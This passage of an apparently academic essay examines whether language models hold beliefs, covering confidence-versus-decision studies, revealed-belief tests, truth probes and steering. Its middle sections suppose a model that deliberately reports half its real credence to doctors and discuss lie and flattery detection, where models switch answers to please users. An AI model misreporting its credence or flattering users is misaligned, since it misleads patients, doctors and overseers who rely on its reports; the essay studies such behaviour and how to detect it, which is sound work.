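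*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar gap. Models chose whether to answer or abstain, and wrong answers were penalised. Their stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering even when the penalties were high. They would have lost far less by following a simple rule that used their stated confidence to decide when to abstain. By contrast, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports a close link between confidence and decisions. Four models that do not reason before answering gave an answer and a confidence figure, then decided whether to pass the answer on to a user. Their confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. If the models could see their earlier figures when they decided, they may just have been keeping their decisions consistent with those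 figures.

When a model's report and action conflict, the model may have a second, hidden credence, or it may just be bad at turning credences into decisions. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguished these explanations using problems whose correct probabilities they knew. They divided the loss from each decision into the part due to having the wrong credence and the part due to choosing an action that doesn't fit the reported credence.

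Suppose a patient's true chance of illness is 40 per cent, and the rule is to order a test whenever the chance is above a third. A model that reports 20 per cent and orders no test has given the wrong probability, though its decision fits its report. If it reports 40 per cent and still orders no test, the probability is right but the decision doesn't follow from it.

On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 made neither error when it reasoned moderately before answering, but it often made the second when it didn't reason. Sun and colleagues then gave GPT-5.5 the probabilities and asked it only to choose an action. Without reasoning, it chose one that didn't fit the given probability in 10 to 13 per cent of cases. A hidden credence can't explain those errors, because the relevant probability was in the prompt. Some of the conflicts that Pal and colleagues found may be of this kind, since most of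 the models they tested didn't reason before answering.

### Could the reported credence be the one behind the choices?

Pal and colleagues judged actions by utilities that they assigned to the models. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, instead asked whether *any* utilities would make sense of a model's choices if its reported credences were its real ones. This test doesn't require knowing a model's actual utilities, such as the disutility of a lost point for the kidney model.

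They do not require perfect rationality. They allow for an agent that sometimes picks the worse option but tends to prefer the better one. Formally, the agent sets the probability *q*ₐ of each action *a* so as to maximise

Σₐ *q*ₐ × *U*(*a*) − *C*(*q*)

Here *U*(*a*) is the action's expected utility, given the agent's credence. *C* is a penalty that depends only on the probabilities of the actions, and it might represent the effort of choosing carefully or departing from a habit. With one common choice of *C*, an agent for whom testing the patient is one unit better than not testing him will order the test 73 per cent of the time. That choice of *C* gives the same formula that turns a model's logits into probabilities.

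In this description, the patient's record affects the agent's choice only through its credence. Two conditions follow:

- **Sufficiency.** The report must contain everything the agent knows that bears on its choice. Take all the patients to whom the model gives a 30 per cent chance of illness. If it diagnoses some of them as ill, they should be ill no more often than the rest. If half of them are ill and only a fifth of the rest are, the model's choices contain information that its reports leave out.
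- **Monotonicity.** As the reported credence rises, the agent's choices must shift towards actions that are worth relatively more if the patient is ill.

Yamin and colleagues proved that these conditions are jointly necessary and sufficient. If either fails, no agent of this kind could have the reported credences and make the observed choices, whatever its utilities. If both hold, some such agent would produce the same reports, choices and outcomes, though the proof of this half allows a slightly wider range of costs *C*. So a researcher with only these data and no assumptions about the model's utilities cannot devise a stricter test.

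They applied the test to Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1, and GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, counting the two GPT-5 settings as separate models. Two of the four tasks were to diagnose heart disease and diabetes, using real data. The other two were to diagnose the causes of fever and of crying in children, using a specialist's statistical models. They sampled 200 cases for each task, with five repetitions. The language models reported a probability in one conversation, and in another they chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

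Sufficiency failed in all 16 pairs of model and task, by a statistical measure of shared information. To see how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's real condition from the report alone, and then from the report and the choice together. The table shows how much knowing the choice reduced the error. The figure for Llama on diabetes is calculated from the averages they report.

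| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18% | 10% | 22% | 15% |
| Crying | 6% | 7% | −3% | 11% |
| Fever | 0% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Diabetes | 0% | 1% | 0% | 30% |

The stronger models' reports thus left out little on most tasks, but heart disease is a clear exception. By this second measure, knowing the choice clearly improved the predictions in only eight of the 16 pairs, so the claim that every pair fails depends on the more sensitive test. A model can also do well on this measure simply by giving nearly every patient the same diagnosis, because its choices can then add almost no information to its reports.

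Strict monotonicity clearly held in nine pairs. In six others, choices may not have changed at all between some levels of reported risk. Llama violated even the weaker requirement on fever, where its choices sometimes moved in the wrong direction. No model clearly met strict monotonicity on diabetes, which fits the suspicion that good sufficiency results on that task partly reflect choices that hardly varied.

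A model can fail the sufficiency test without hiding anything. Suppose the kidney model has one credence about each patient, but its reports scatter around that credence, and its choices in a separate conversation scatter too. It may then report 30 per cent for two patients when its credences are 25 and 35 per cent. It will diagnose the second patient more often, and if its credences are at all accurate, that patient is more likely to be ill. The choices would add information to the reports even though both came honestly from a single credence. Failing the test rules out only the strict claim that the reported number *is* the credence.

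Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' credences were coherent. A model's credence about a patient with an unknown attribute should be the average of its credences about patients with each value of that attribute, weighted by how likely it thinks each value is. For example, if it gives smokers a 50 per cent chance of illness and non-smokers 20 per cent, and thinks this patient has a one in three chance of being a smoker, it should give him a 30 per cent chance of illness. The models usually missed this average by much more than an ordinary statistical model did. Those that did well when their reports were compared with their choices didn't necessarily do well here. A behaviourist who follows de Finetti can treat such figures as real but incoherent credences, whereas one who follows Savage cannot.

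### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder drop the assumption that any single answer equals the model's credence, and ask whether one hidden number for each case can predict all the answers. Besides kidney disease, they tested models on the party game Werewolf, where players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and on predicting the results of social science experiments. Each domain had 500 cases.

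Each case came with 16 prompts, each in a separate conversation. Three were questions about how likely something was, one answered with a number and two by multiple choice. The other 13 required a decision. One of these was simply whether to screen the patient, vote against the player or, for the experiments, make a similar practical choice. The remaining 12 presented four decisions in three ways each. For instance, a screening decision could be presented as a rule to screen if the probability of illness is at least 20 per cent, as a choice where missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or as a bet on illness that wins four points or loses one. The threshold is 20 per cent in all three versions.

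The method works as follows:

1. Assume that the model has a hidden degree of belief *z*, between 0 and 1, about each case.
2. Assume that its numerical reports scatter around *z*. This fixes the scale, so that a *z* of 0.3 corresponds to an average report of 30 per cent.
3. Assume that the model becomes more likely to say yes to each decision as *z* rises. The formula is logit(probability of yes) = *α* + *β* × logit(*z*), where *β* is positive and logit(*z*) is the logarithm of the odds, *z*/(1 − *z*).
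4. Estimate *α* and *β* for each prompt from a large set of cases, then keep them fixed.
5. For new cases, infer *z* from some of the answers and use it to predict the others.

In step 3, *α* and *β* determine the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and how sharply the probability of a yes changes around that value. If the value is 0.2 and *β* is 2, the model screens about 17 per cent of patients with a *z* of 0.1, half of those with 0.2, and 75 per cent of those with 0.3. A larger *β* would bring the model closer to a strict rule of screening every patient above 0.2 and none below it.

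The restriction to answers that rise with *z* is essential. Without some restriction, any behaviour would fit one hidden number, because a number with enough decimal places could encode all 16 answers. This restriction requires the number to work roughly as a degree of belief does.

Smolin and Wilder used the hidden number *z* to predict the models' decisions from their answers to the likelihood questions, and vice versa. They scored the predictions by how often they put two cases in the right order; guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable of the nine models, the scores were between 0.8 and 0.95, and *z* explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Less capable models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one, or a more flexible relationship between *z* and the answers, made almost no difference.

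These results strongly support a claim about revealed belief, that in these tasks a capable model's reports and decisions vary together as if one degree of belief lay behind them. A Davidsonian interpretationist can say that such a model has that degree of belief, because attributing it predicts what the model will do. For the best models, a single numerical report was more than 90 per cent as predictive, measured above chance, as all the other answers combined, so the doctor doesn't need to ask a good model 16 questions to find out roughly what it will recommend.

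The method also predicted kinds of decision to which it had not been fitted. Smolin and Wilder fitted it to two of the three ways of presenting a decision and tested it on the third, did the same with the three domains, and then changed both at once. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered the cases almost perfectly, and *z* still explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation, though less for Werewolf when they inferred *z* from reports alone. A table of past answers could not predict these new cases, so the result suggests that "belief" picks out a pattern that extends beyond the questions from which they inferred it.

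The way the prompt presented the decision affected less capable models, which often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to screen a patient under an equivalent rule. This could explain why the kidney model gives a probability of 70 per cent but turns down the bet. Smolin and Wilder conclude that weaker models can have degrees of belief that are not probabilities. The behaviourist can then say that such a model is surer about one patient than another, but has less reason to say that it is 70 per cent sure about either. These effects were largely absent in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, whose thresholds were close to those in the instructions.

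Smolin and Wilder's method tests something different from Pal and colleagues' betting experiment, which may help explain why the results look so different. A model that always demands much better odds than its reports justify would pass Smolin and Wilder's test because its bets would be easy to predict, but fail Pal and colleagues' test because those bets would be irrational. The models are also up to two years apart in age, and betting against a market is harder than deciding whether to accept fixed odds.

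Smolin and Wilder's results don't show that *z* exists before the model starts to answer. Nearly every prompt they print tells the model to give its reasoning first. The model could estimate the probability afresh each time and compare it with the threshold, and its answers would still agree if its estimates were stable. When the researchers continued several conversations from the same reasoning, the reports were more alike than when the reasoning differed, so at least part of the belief forms as the model reasons.

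A spreadsheet would also do very well on this test. Suppose a hospital uses one to calculate a patient's risk of kidney disease from age, weight and medical history, and to recommend screening whenever the risk is above a threshold the doctor sets. Its 16 answers would fit one number perfectly. The behaviourist could accept that the spreadsheet has a tiny belief about the patient, or require a much wider range of behaviour, as Ryle did. Requiring more behaviour seems better. A language model can meet more of that requirement, since it can explain the risk, answer objections and draw conclusions about diet, but the 16 prompts do not test most of these abilities.

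### Consistent misreporting

Suppose a model reports to doctors half its real credence that a patient is ill, perhaps because its training rewarded it for not alarming them. When its real credence is 40 per cent, it reports 20. But it bases its screening decisions on its real credence. It treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, so it screens a patient whenever that credence is 20 per cent or more.

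This model would pass Yamin and colleagues' test. Its reports contain all its information, since anyone could recover the real credence by doubling them, and it screens more often as they rise. An observer would see it screen everyone with a reported risk of 10 per cent or more, and would conclude that it reports honestly and treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm. The test assumes nothing about the model's preferences, so it cannot exclude deliberate misreporting, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge.

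Some of Smolin and Wilder's prompts state the threshold, so they could expose a model that reports half its actual credence. If the doctor told such a model to screen at 20 per cent, it would start screening patients for whom it reports 10 per cent. Whatever the instructed threshold, its apparent threshold would be half as high. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the instructed ones, which is evidence against this kind of misreporting. A threshold that differed from the instructed one would not prove misreporting, since the model might just follow instructions badly.

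Training can make a model's reports and decisions diverge without any intention to mislead. When Sun and colleagues rewarded models only for good decisions, the decisions improved but the reported credences did not. They suspect that the models learned to go directly from the evidence to the action. Similarly, if a developer trained the kidney model only on whether it ordered the right tests, its choices might become better informed than its reports.

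Comparing a model's reports with its choices would not expose a model that misrepresented its credence in the same way in both. If it reports half its credence, and bets and screens patients as if that were its credence, a single number fits everything it does. The doctor might notice that about 40 per cent of the patients it gives a 20 per cent chance of being ill turn out to be ill. But an honest model that underestimated the risk would produce the same figures. As with the priest and his devout colleague, a behaviourist can tell these two models apart only by how they would behave in other situations. Someone who thinks the first model really has a credence of 40 per cent must say what that credence consists in, and look for it among the activations that lead from the patient's record to the answer.

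## Belief as a state inside the model

The model that reports half its credence might encode the real figure, 40 per cent, in its activations. A researcher who wants to find it must first decide what would count as finding it, because the activations carry a lot of information about the patient, most of which is nothing like a belief.

### Four standards for an inner belief

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish what we can learn from a thing from what the thing itself believes. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals went past, but the snow does not believe that a fox went past. Similarly, a model's activations may carry information about a patient's age, the length of his file and the doctor's spelling, and a good enough decoder could recover all three.

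Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a state should meet before anyone treats it as a belief. Each is a matter of degree.

- **Accuracy.** The state should mostly be right about things the model ought to know. A state that tracked what is true in Tolkien's Middle-earth could be consistent, cover every subject and guide the model's fan fiction, but it would be wrong about the real world.
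- **Coherence.** A sentence and its negation should get opposite values, rewordings should get the same value, and the method of reading the state should also work for sentences joined by "and" or "or". A state could be right about simple sentences on every subject, and guide the model's answers to them, yet mark both "the patient is ill" and "the patient is not ill" as true.
- **Uniformity.** One method of reading the state should work for every subject. A model might track the truth about illnesses in one way and the truth about cities in another, and use each accurately and consistently, without having any state that did both jobs.
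- **Use.** The model should use the state as a belief when it works out what to say. A state could separate true sentences from false ones in every subject and still be a by-product that affects nothing the model does.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on easy questions, so a model can still have some false beliefs, as people do. Someone interpreting an unknown language would likewise start by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it is raining, but wouldn't assume the same about monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, because a developer could train a model only on falsehoods, but they rejected this mainly because reasonableness is much harder to test.

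Uniformity is partly a matter of convenience, as they acknowledge. If a model tracked the truth in a different way on each subject, it would still have beliefs in a sense, but nobody could learn to read them on one subject and apply the same method to another. Use matters most here, because the snow lacks it.

### Answerable to truth

Hofweber and colleagues add a further demand. Someone who imagines that she is the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake if she is really an accountant. If she believes it, her belief is defective simply because it is false. They conclude that a state is a belief only if truth is the standard it has to meet, and they reach different verdicts on different kinds of training:

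- A model that has only learned to predict ordinary text generally has no beliefs. The job of its inner states is to help with prediction, so if a false but simpler picture of the world predicted the text better, there would be nothing wrong with that picture.
- A model may have beliefs if its post-training rewards truthful answers, because its states then acquire a second job.
- A model that receives images of its surroundings from a camera may have them too, since perception ties its states to how things are.
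- So may a model whose developers chose its training text for being true. Text that merely happens to be true is not enough.

These verdicts are tentative. Hofweber and colleagues note, for example, that people who rate a model's answers can only reward what they think is true.

The demand for truth also gives a model a reason to be coherent. A model that only has to predict text from the internet has no such reason, because that text contradicts itself. But in 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. For example, the incoherent doctor had credences of 0.6 that her patient is ill and 0.5 that he isn't. We can measure her inaccuracy by squaring the distance of each credence from the truth and adding the squares. The total is 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41 if he is ill and 0.6² + 0.5² =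 0.61 if he isn't. Coherent credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would reduce these totals to 0.405 and 0.605.

The verdict on models trained only to predict text is open to doubt. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet we track the truth as a by-product. Hofweber and colleagues could answer that human beliefs acquired the function of being true because true beliefs helped our ancestors survive. But then a model's states could acquire the same function because being true helps with prediction.

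Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe one way this can happen in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a very small model on data in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so knowing whether the last statement was true helped to predict the next. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false, which improved its predictions. If such a model treats what follows a false statement as unreliable, it is hard to see why its state falls short of belief merely because nobody rewarded truthfulness.

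Hofweber and colleagues' demand also has the odd consequence that belief, in their sense, depends partly on a model's history. Two models could have exactly the same parameters even if one learned from text that was true by luck and the other from text that its developers had checked. All their activations and answers would match, but only the second model could count as having beliefs. Neither probing the models nor offering them bets could reveal this difference.

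### How a probe is trained and tested

Whatever their origin, researchers usually look for such states with a probe. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, an earlier paper by the same two philosophers, describe the standard procedure:

1. Collect statements that are clearly true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and label them.
2. Feed each statement to the language model and record its activations at one layer (one stage of its computation), usually for the last word, since by then the model has processed the whole sentence.
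3. Give the probe only these activations. In the simplest kind, a linear probe, it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total *s* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). A total of 1.5 gives 0.82.
4. Adjust the weights until true statements score close to 1 and false ones close to 0.
5. Test the probe on statements about a subject it has not seen.

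The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers call it a truth direction if moving along it raises the score. They need this test because a probe trained on statements about cities may have learned only about cities.

The first truth probes are now mainly of historical interest. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained them on about 6,000 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the work on a larger model, the probes still did well on subjects they had not been trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested them on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the percentage of statements that the probes classified correctly at three late layers. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

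| Subject | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The probes had apparently learned some property that went with truth in the original sentences and came apart from it when somebody added "not".

Collin Burns and colleagues had trained a probe without labels on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, requiring only that its two scores add up to 1 and lie far apart. Levinstein and Herrmann's version was between 50 and 57 per cent accurate, and at two of the three layers it had mostly learned to detect the word "not". They argue that even a better version could not pick out truth by coherence alone, because many other properties satisfy the same requirement. For example, if the probability that a statement is both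 true and commonly believed is 0.6, the probability that it is false or not commonly believed is 0.4, and these also add up to 1.

More recent probes handle negation better. The 2026 paper *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that a probe trained on plain facts classified almost all negated ones backwards in some early layers, but generalised well from the middle layers onward. This shows that the older failure was not inevitable, but does not explain it, since Levinstein and Herrmann used layers near the end of their model.

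Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how well probes transfer between five kinds of truth: truths of definition, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, which is good evidence of accuracy and some uniformity. But among the fictional statements, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counted as true. A direction that groups this with "water boils at 100°C" marks something like "correct to say here", which is a little different from what the model takes the world to be like.

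### Changing the state

A successful probe shows that information is present in the model's activations. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers alter the activations while the model is running and observe its behaviour. The usual method, steering, adds a fixed vector to the activations to push them in a chosen direction.

Herrmann and Levinstein give a hypothetical example of a convincing result. Someone who is going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. The researcher then pushes the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, its advice has changed as it would if the model had lost the belief.

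Most experiments test something narrower. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), steering along truth directions made models switch between calling statements true and calling them false in almost all cases, with Qwen models as the main exception. But a direction that merely made the word "True" more likely would have the same effect. This possibility is worth taking seriously because *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a "factuality" direction that, in simple contexts, pushed a model towards answering yes to every question. On questions about chakras, steering along this direction had opposite effects with an empty context and in the middle of a long conversation.

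Researchers therefore need controls. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether steering shifts the probability of correct words more than that of random ones. Another control is to steer the model equally strongly in an unrelated direction. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), moving from one end of a learned correctness direction to the other changed a model's results by 9.1 percentage points, while a random direction changed them by less than one. But *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) steered the answer a model had settled on before it wrote out its reasoning, and found that unrelated directions also flipped a fair number of answers, especially in smaller models.

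Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) report the largest effect on a decision, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. They then selected 50 questions it had answered correctly: 25 where the probability of its best answer was far above that of abstaining, and 25 where the two were close. They subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first to get a "high-confidence" direction, and steered the model with it on 500 other questions. The model abstained 66.5 per cent of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7 per cent under the strongest push towards high confidence.

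This shows that the state affects what the model does. It is less clear that the state is confidence in an answer, because the gap that defined the direction includes the probability of abstaining. A direction that represents willingness to answer might have the same effect. The accuracy figures are consistent with this. The model went from answering 33.5 per cent of the questions to answering 93 per cent, but its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent. If its answers to the original questions stayed the same, it got about half of the additional ones right, so the questions it had been skipping were not much harder for it.

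Kumaran and colleagues reply with a statistical analysis. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and about a quarter to a change in how readily the model abstains at a given confidence. But their measure of this shift again includes the probability of abstaining, and the model always chose the most probable option. So the analysis shows little more than that the model abstained because abstaining had become its most probable output. Deriving the direction from questions with no option to abstain would give stronger evidence.

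In the later study of reports and decisions, Kumaran started from the confidence that models state. He took the direction in Gemma 4 that went with high stated confidence and removed the part it shared with a direction that tracked correctness. Pushing the remainder towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Pushing it towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained anyway. This is closer to what an internal credence would have to be, since one state is connected with both the report and the decision. But because Kumaran had removed the part that tracked correctness, the result is better evidence that the model uses this state than that the state is accurate.

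Ying and colleagues found the reverse. They trained probes on all their kinds of truth and lying together and found a general direction that worked for every kind. They also isolated specific directions that each worked for only one kind. They then steered a smaller Llama model along each direction and compared the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers to factual questions. Most of the specific directions raised the ratio of right to wrong, and the average across all of them was a rise of about 5 per cent. The general direction lowered the ratio by about 7 per cent. So the general direction is accurate and uniform but seems to fail the test of use.

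One explanation from Ying and colleagues is that the general direction is only a mixture of specific ones, which the model uses separately. Another is that part of the mixture has to do with flattering the user, which does not help with factual questions. If the first is right, the model may have something like beliefs about each subject but no single state that records what it believes. The effects were small, however, and seldom turned a wrong answer into a right one.

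### When the probe and the answer disagree

Burns and colleagues reported that their probes were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. This might mean that the models sometimes represented the truth but gave a different answer. But a probe can also be more accurate than the model whose activations it reads. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to a nephew whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The nephew makes excellent forecasts by reversing all his uncle's advice. These forecasts are based entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not the uncle's opinions, and he buys shares according to his own forecasts.

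A model may also be playing a role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Like an actor, a model that writes a false line for a character is not lying, even if a probe correctly marks the line as false.

Probes trained on ordinary truths could barely detect flattery, which ought to be a clearer case. Ying and colleagues asked Llama science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a message in which the user claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and named an answer. They counted the model's answer as a lie if it switched to the user's, and as honest if it kept its own. Given one lie and one honest answer, the probes ranked them correctly about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

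Ying and colleagues treat this as a failure of the probes. But a doctorate in mathematics is some evidence that its holder is right, so in some of these cases the model may have come to believe the new answer. That answer would then be honest, and a good probe should not flag it. A probe trained on the flattery cases themselves separated them almost perfectly, so the model's activations do differ when it switches answers. They might differ because it is saying something it does not believe, or only because it is deferring to someone.

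In another test, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and counted *true* statements as the lies, because they went against the instruction. A probe that tracked literal truth would therefore get nearly every pair wrong, and one that tracked obedience to the instruction would get nearly every pair right. The probes again scored about 55 per cent, so they tracked neither truth nor obedience.

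These results make it hard to interpret the probe's "false" in the kidney case. The model might have given the doctor the answer she expected. But if the probe was trained only on settled facts, nobody knows what it should return for a sentence that is probably true, and "false" may just mean a score of 0.45.

### A degree of belief, or a classifier's score?

Training penalises the probe, not the language model, for scores far from the truth, so the probe learns to estimate how often statements with similar activations are true. A score of 0.45 is an estimate of that frequency. The model's own credence may be much higher, like that of the doctor who was 95 per cent sure of diagnoses that were right only 60 per cent of the time.

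Burns and colleagues' probe is even less suited to measuring credences. Its training includes a penalty equal to the square of the smaller score in each pair. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give only 0.0001, so training pushes the scores towards 0 and 1 however unsure the model is.

Levinstein and Herrmann suggest training the probe on chances instead of truths. A prompt might describe an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, and the researcher would label "the ball drawn is purple" as 0.4. The probe would then learn from cases where a well-informed model ought to be uncertain. But the probe might only learn to recognise statements about proportions, so researchers would have to test it on a case like the kidney patient, where the prompt states no chance.

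Steering can also test whether a state is a credence. If it is, pushing the state by a certain amount should change the model's stated probability and its bets to match. A push that raises the stated probability from 40 to 70 per cent should also make the model accept bets that are worth taking at 70 per cent and refuse those that are not. Kumaran and colleagues found that stronger pushes had larger effects on abstention. This graded effect is a good start, but it does not establish which probability each level of the state represents.

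Hofweber and colleagues measure credence using the normalised principle that Keeling and Street criticised, not a probe. This principle compares the probabilities of a yes and a no. They acknowledge that it measures revealed belief and would not work for a model that lies. So they require an inner state for a model to have beliefs, but rely on its answers to measure how strong those beliefs are.

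### Does interpretability need behaviour?

Friedman and Duede doubt that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, can identify beliefs without much help from the study of behaviour. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and plan the whole defence on that basis without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she does, covers many subjects and has to be fairly consistent, so a state of this kind could meet much the same standards as a belief.

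*Hidden Commitment* (2026) describes a state that might well be an acceptance. It reports an experiment in which a Qwen model received questions along with two documents, and identifies a direction in the model that corresponded to which document it would follow. Without steering, the model followed the second document 51.5 per cent of the time. Steering one way along this direction raised this to 74.7 per cent of the cases where it chose, and steering the other way lowered it to 32.2 per cent, while steering along a random direction made almost no difference. The state clearly affects the answer, but the model may be taking a document as the basis for its answer without believing it, as the lawyer does with her client's story.

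Friedman and Duede say we have to look at different situations to tell belief from acceptance. What someone accepts varies with what is at stake. A lawyer who assumes her client is innocent will stop assuming it if he asks to borrow her car. Beliefs stay much the same across situations and respond to evidence. Training a probe on labelled sentences doesn't show whether the state it detects varies with the stakes or responds to evidence.

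Friedman and Duede also borrow an argument from neuroscience. John Krakauer and colleagues argued that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Biologists had to notice that birds fly by flapping their wings before they could ask what feathers contribute. Friedman and Duede likewise want researchers to study how a model behaves across many prompts, conversations and tools before looking inside it. They also suggest that we can answer many practical questions about models, such as whether to trust them, without deciding whether they have mental states.

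The argument about acceptance seems right, and it is a good reason not to trust a probe that nobody has tested against varied behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein could agree, since their standard of use already requires the state to guide what the model does. But it does not follow that belief is a pattern of behaviour. Behaviour can help us find a state that is not itself behaviour, just as biologists needed to see birds fly in order to understand feathers.

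Researchers can also combine the two methods by raising the stakes or supplying new evidence, then checking whether the model's internal state changes as well as its answer. If the state changed with the evidence but not with the stakes, they would have some reason to call it a belief.

Reading an internal state could help with the model that halves its credences when it talks to doctors. Suppose that a researcher finds a state which matches the model's reports and bets about dice, football and the weather, where there is no pressure to reassure anybody, and that changing the state changes both. She then reads the same state for a kidney patient, and it indicates 40 per cent, although the model reports 20 and bets accordingly. She used the model's behaviour to identify the state, but she now has a reason to trust the state over the model's behaviour with this patient.

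Her reasoning works only if the state means the same thing for questions about kidneys as for questions about dice. Ying and colleagues give her reason to be cautious. They found that probes trained on ordinary truths recognised flattery better in models that had only learned to predict text than in the chatbots made from them, so post-training may have changed how the models represent flattery. She could check by steering the state. If the model halves its credence when it reports to doctors, pushing the state from 40 to 60 per cent should raise the reported figure from 20 to 30 per cent.

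## Who holds the revealed belief, and whether it lasts

A disposition has to belong to something. A brittle window's disposition to break belongs to the glass. It is less obvious what has the disposition when a language model tends to say that the Earth is round.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to persuade models of obvious falsehoods. DeepSeek Reasoner at first rejected the claim that the Earth is flat. Later in the conversation, the user asked whether it would be vulnerable and agree, or hide behind its training data, and it replied that the Earth is flat. If someone had asked it in a new conversation at that moment, it would presumably have said that the Earth is round, so the same parameters would have revealed opposite beliefs at the same time.

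### The model, the instance and the conversation

Chalmers denies that the model itself, the obvious candidate, is the believer. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives his three reasons. A model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits everything it does.

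The last reason matters most for revealed belief. DeepSeek has a stable disposition to say the Earth is "round" in ordinary conversations and "flat" after a certain kind of pressure. But we can't say which answer it would give without knowing what is in its context window. Similarly, some steel is tough at room temperature and brittle in severe cold, so we can't say whether a piece of it is brittle now without knowing the temperature.

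The hardware is an even worse candidate. A company may compute one reply in New York and the next in Texas. A single chip can also work on many conversations at once, so it might produce "flat" for one user and "round" for another.

The contradiction disappears if the believer is the instance, meaning the model together with the text in its context window. One instance has come to believe that the Earth is flat and another believes that it is round, as two people might. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* describes Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, where computers around the world maintain the cart but the customer still deals with one real, lasting thing.

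It is harder to say who holds a belief when a company switches models mid-conversation, for instance from a fast one to one that reasons at length. Chalmers attributes the beliefs to the whole conversation, which he calls a thread, whichever models take part. Beckmann and Butlin think such a conversation contains two successive minds.

Their argument depends on how models process text. For each token, a model stores numbers that it uses to process later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st token can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier ones, and each link carries 128 numbers. Some of this information resembles a plan. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before it began writing the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have had to compute its own numbers from the text, and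 might have ended the line with "habit" instead.

Someone interested only in revealed belief has less reason to care about these numbers, because the pattern continues if the second model says and chooses what the first would have. But suppose one model told the doctor 70 per cent and its replacement refused the bet. She has one inconsistent adviser if the thread is the believer, or two advisers who disagree if each instance is a believer. The second description seems more useful because it identifies the source of the inconsistency.

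Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he thinks only the transcript and the shared parameters connect one step of a conversation to the next, so the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. They reply that the stored numbers provide a far richer connection. They do, but the transcript and parameters together determine those numbers almost exactly. When a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually recomputes them from the text and gets nearly the same result. An instance can therefore have a hidden plan, but two instances of one model with the same text can hardly have different ones.

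### The character the model plays

Murray Shanahan and others describe language models as role-players that can produce a huge range of characters. On this account, DeepSeek first played a sober assistant and then a trusting friend, and neither performance shows what the model itself believes.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, users are talking to something like a character in a story, usually the same one.

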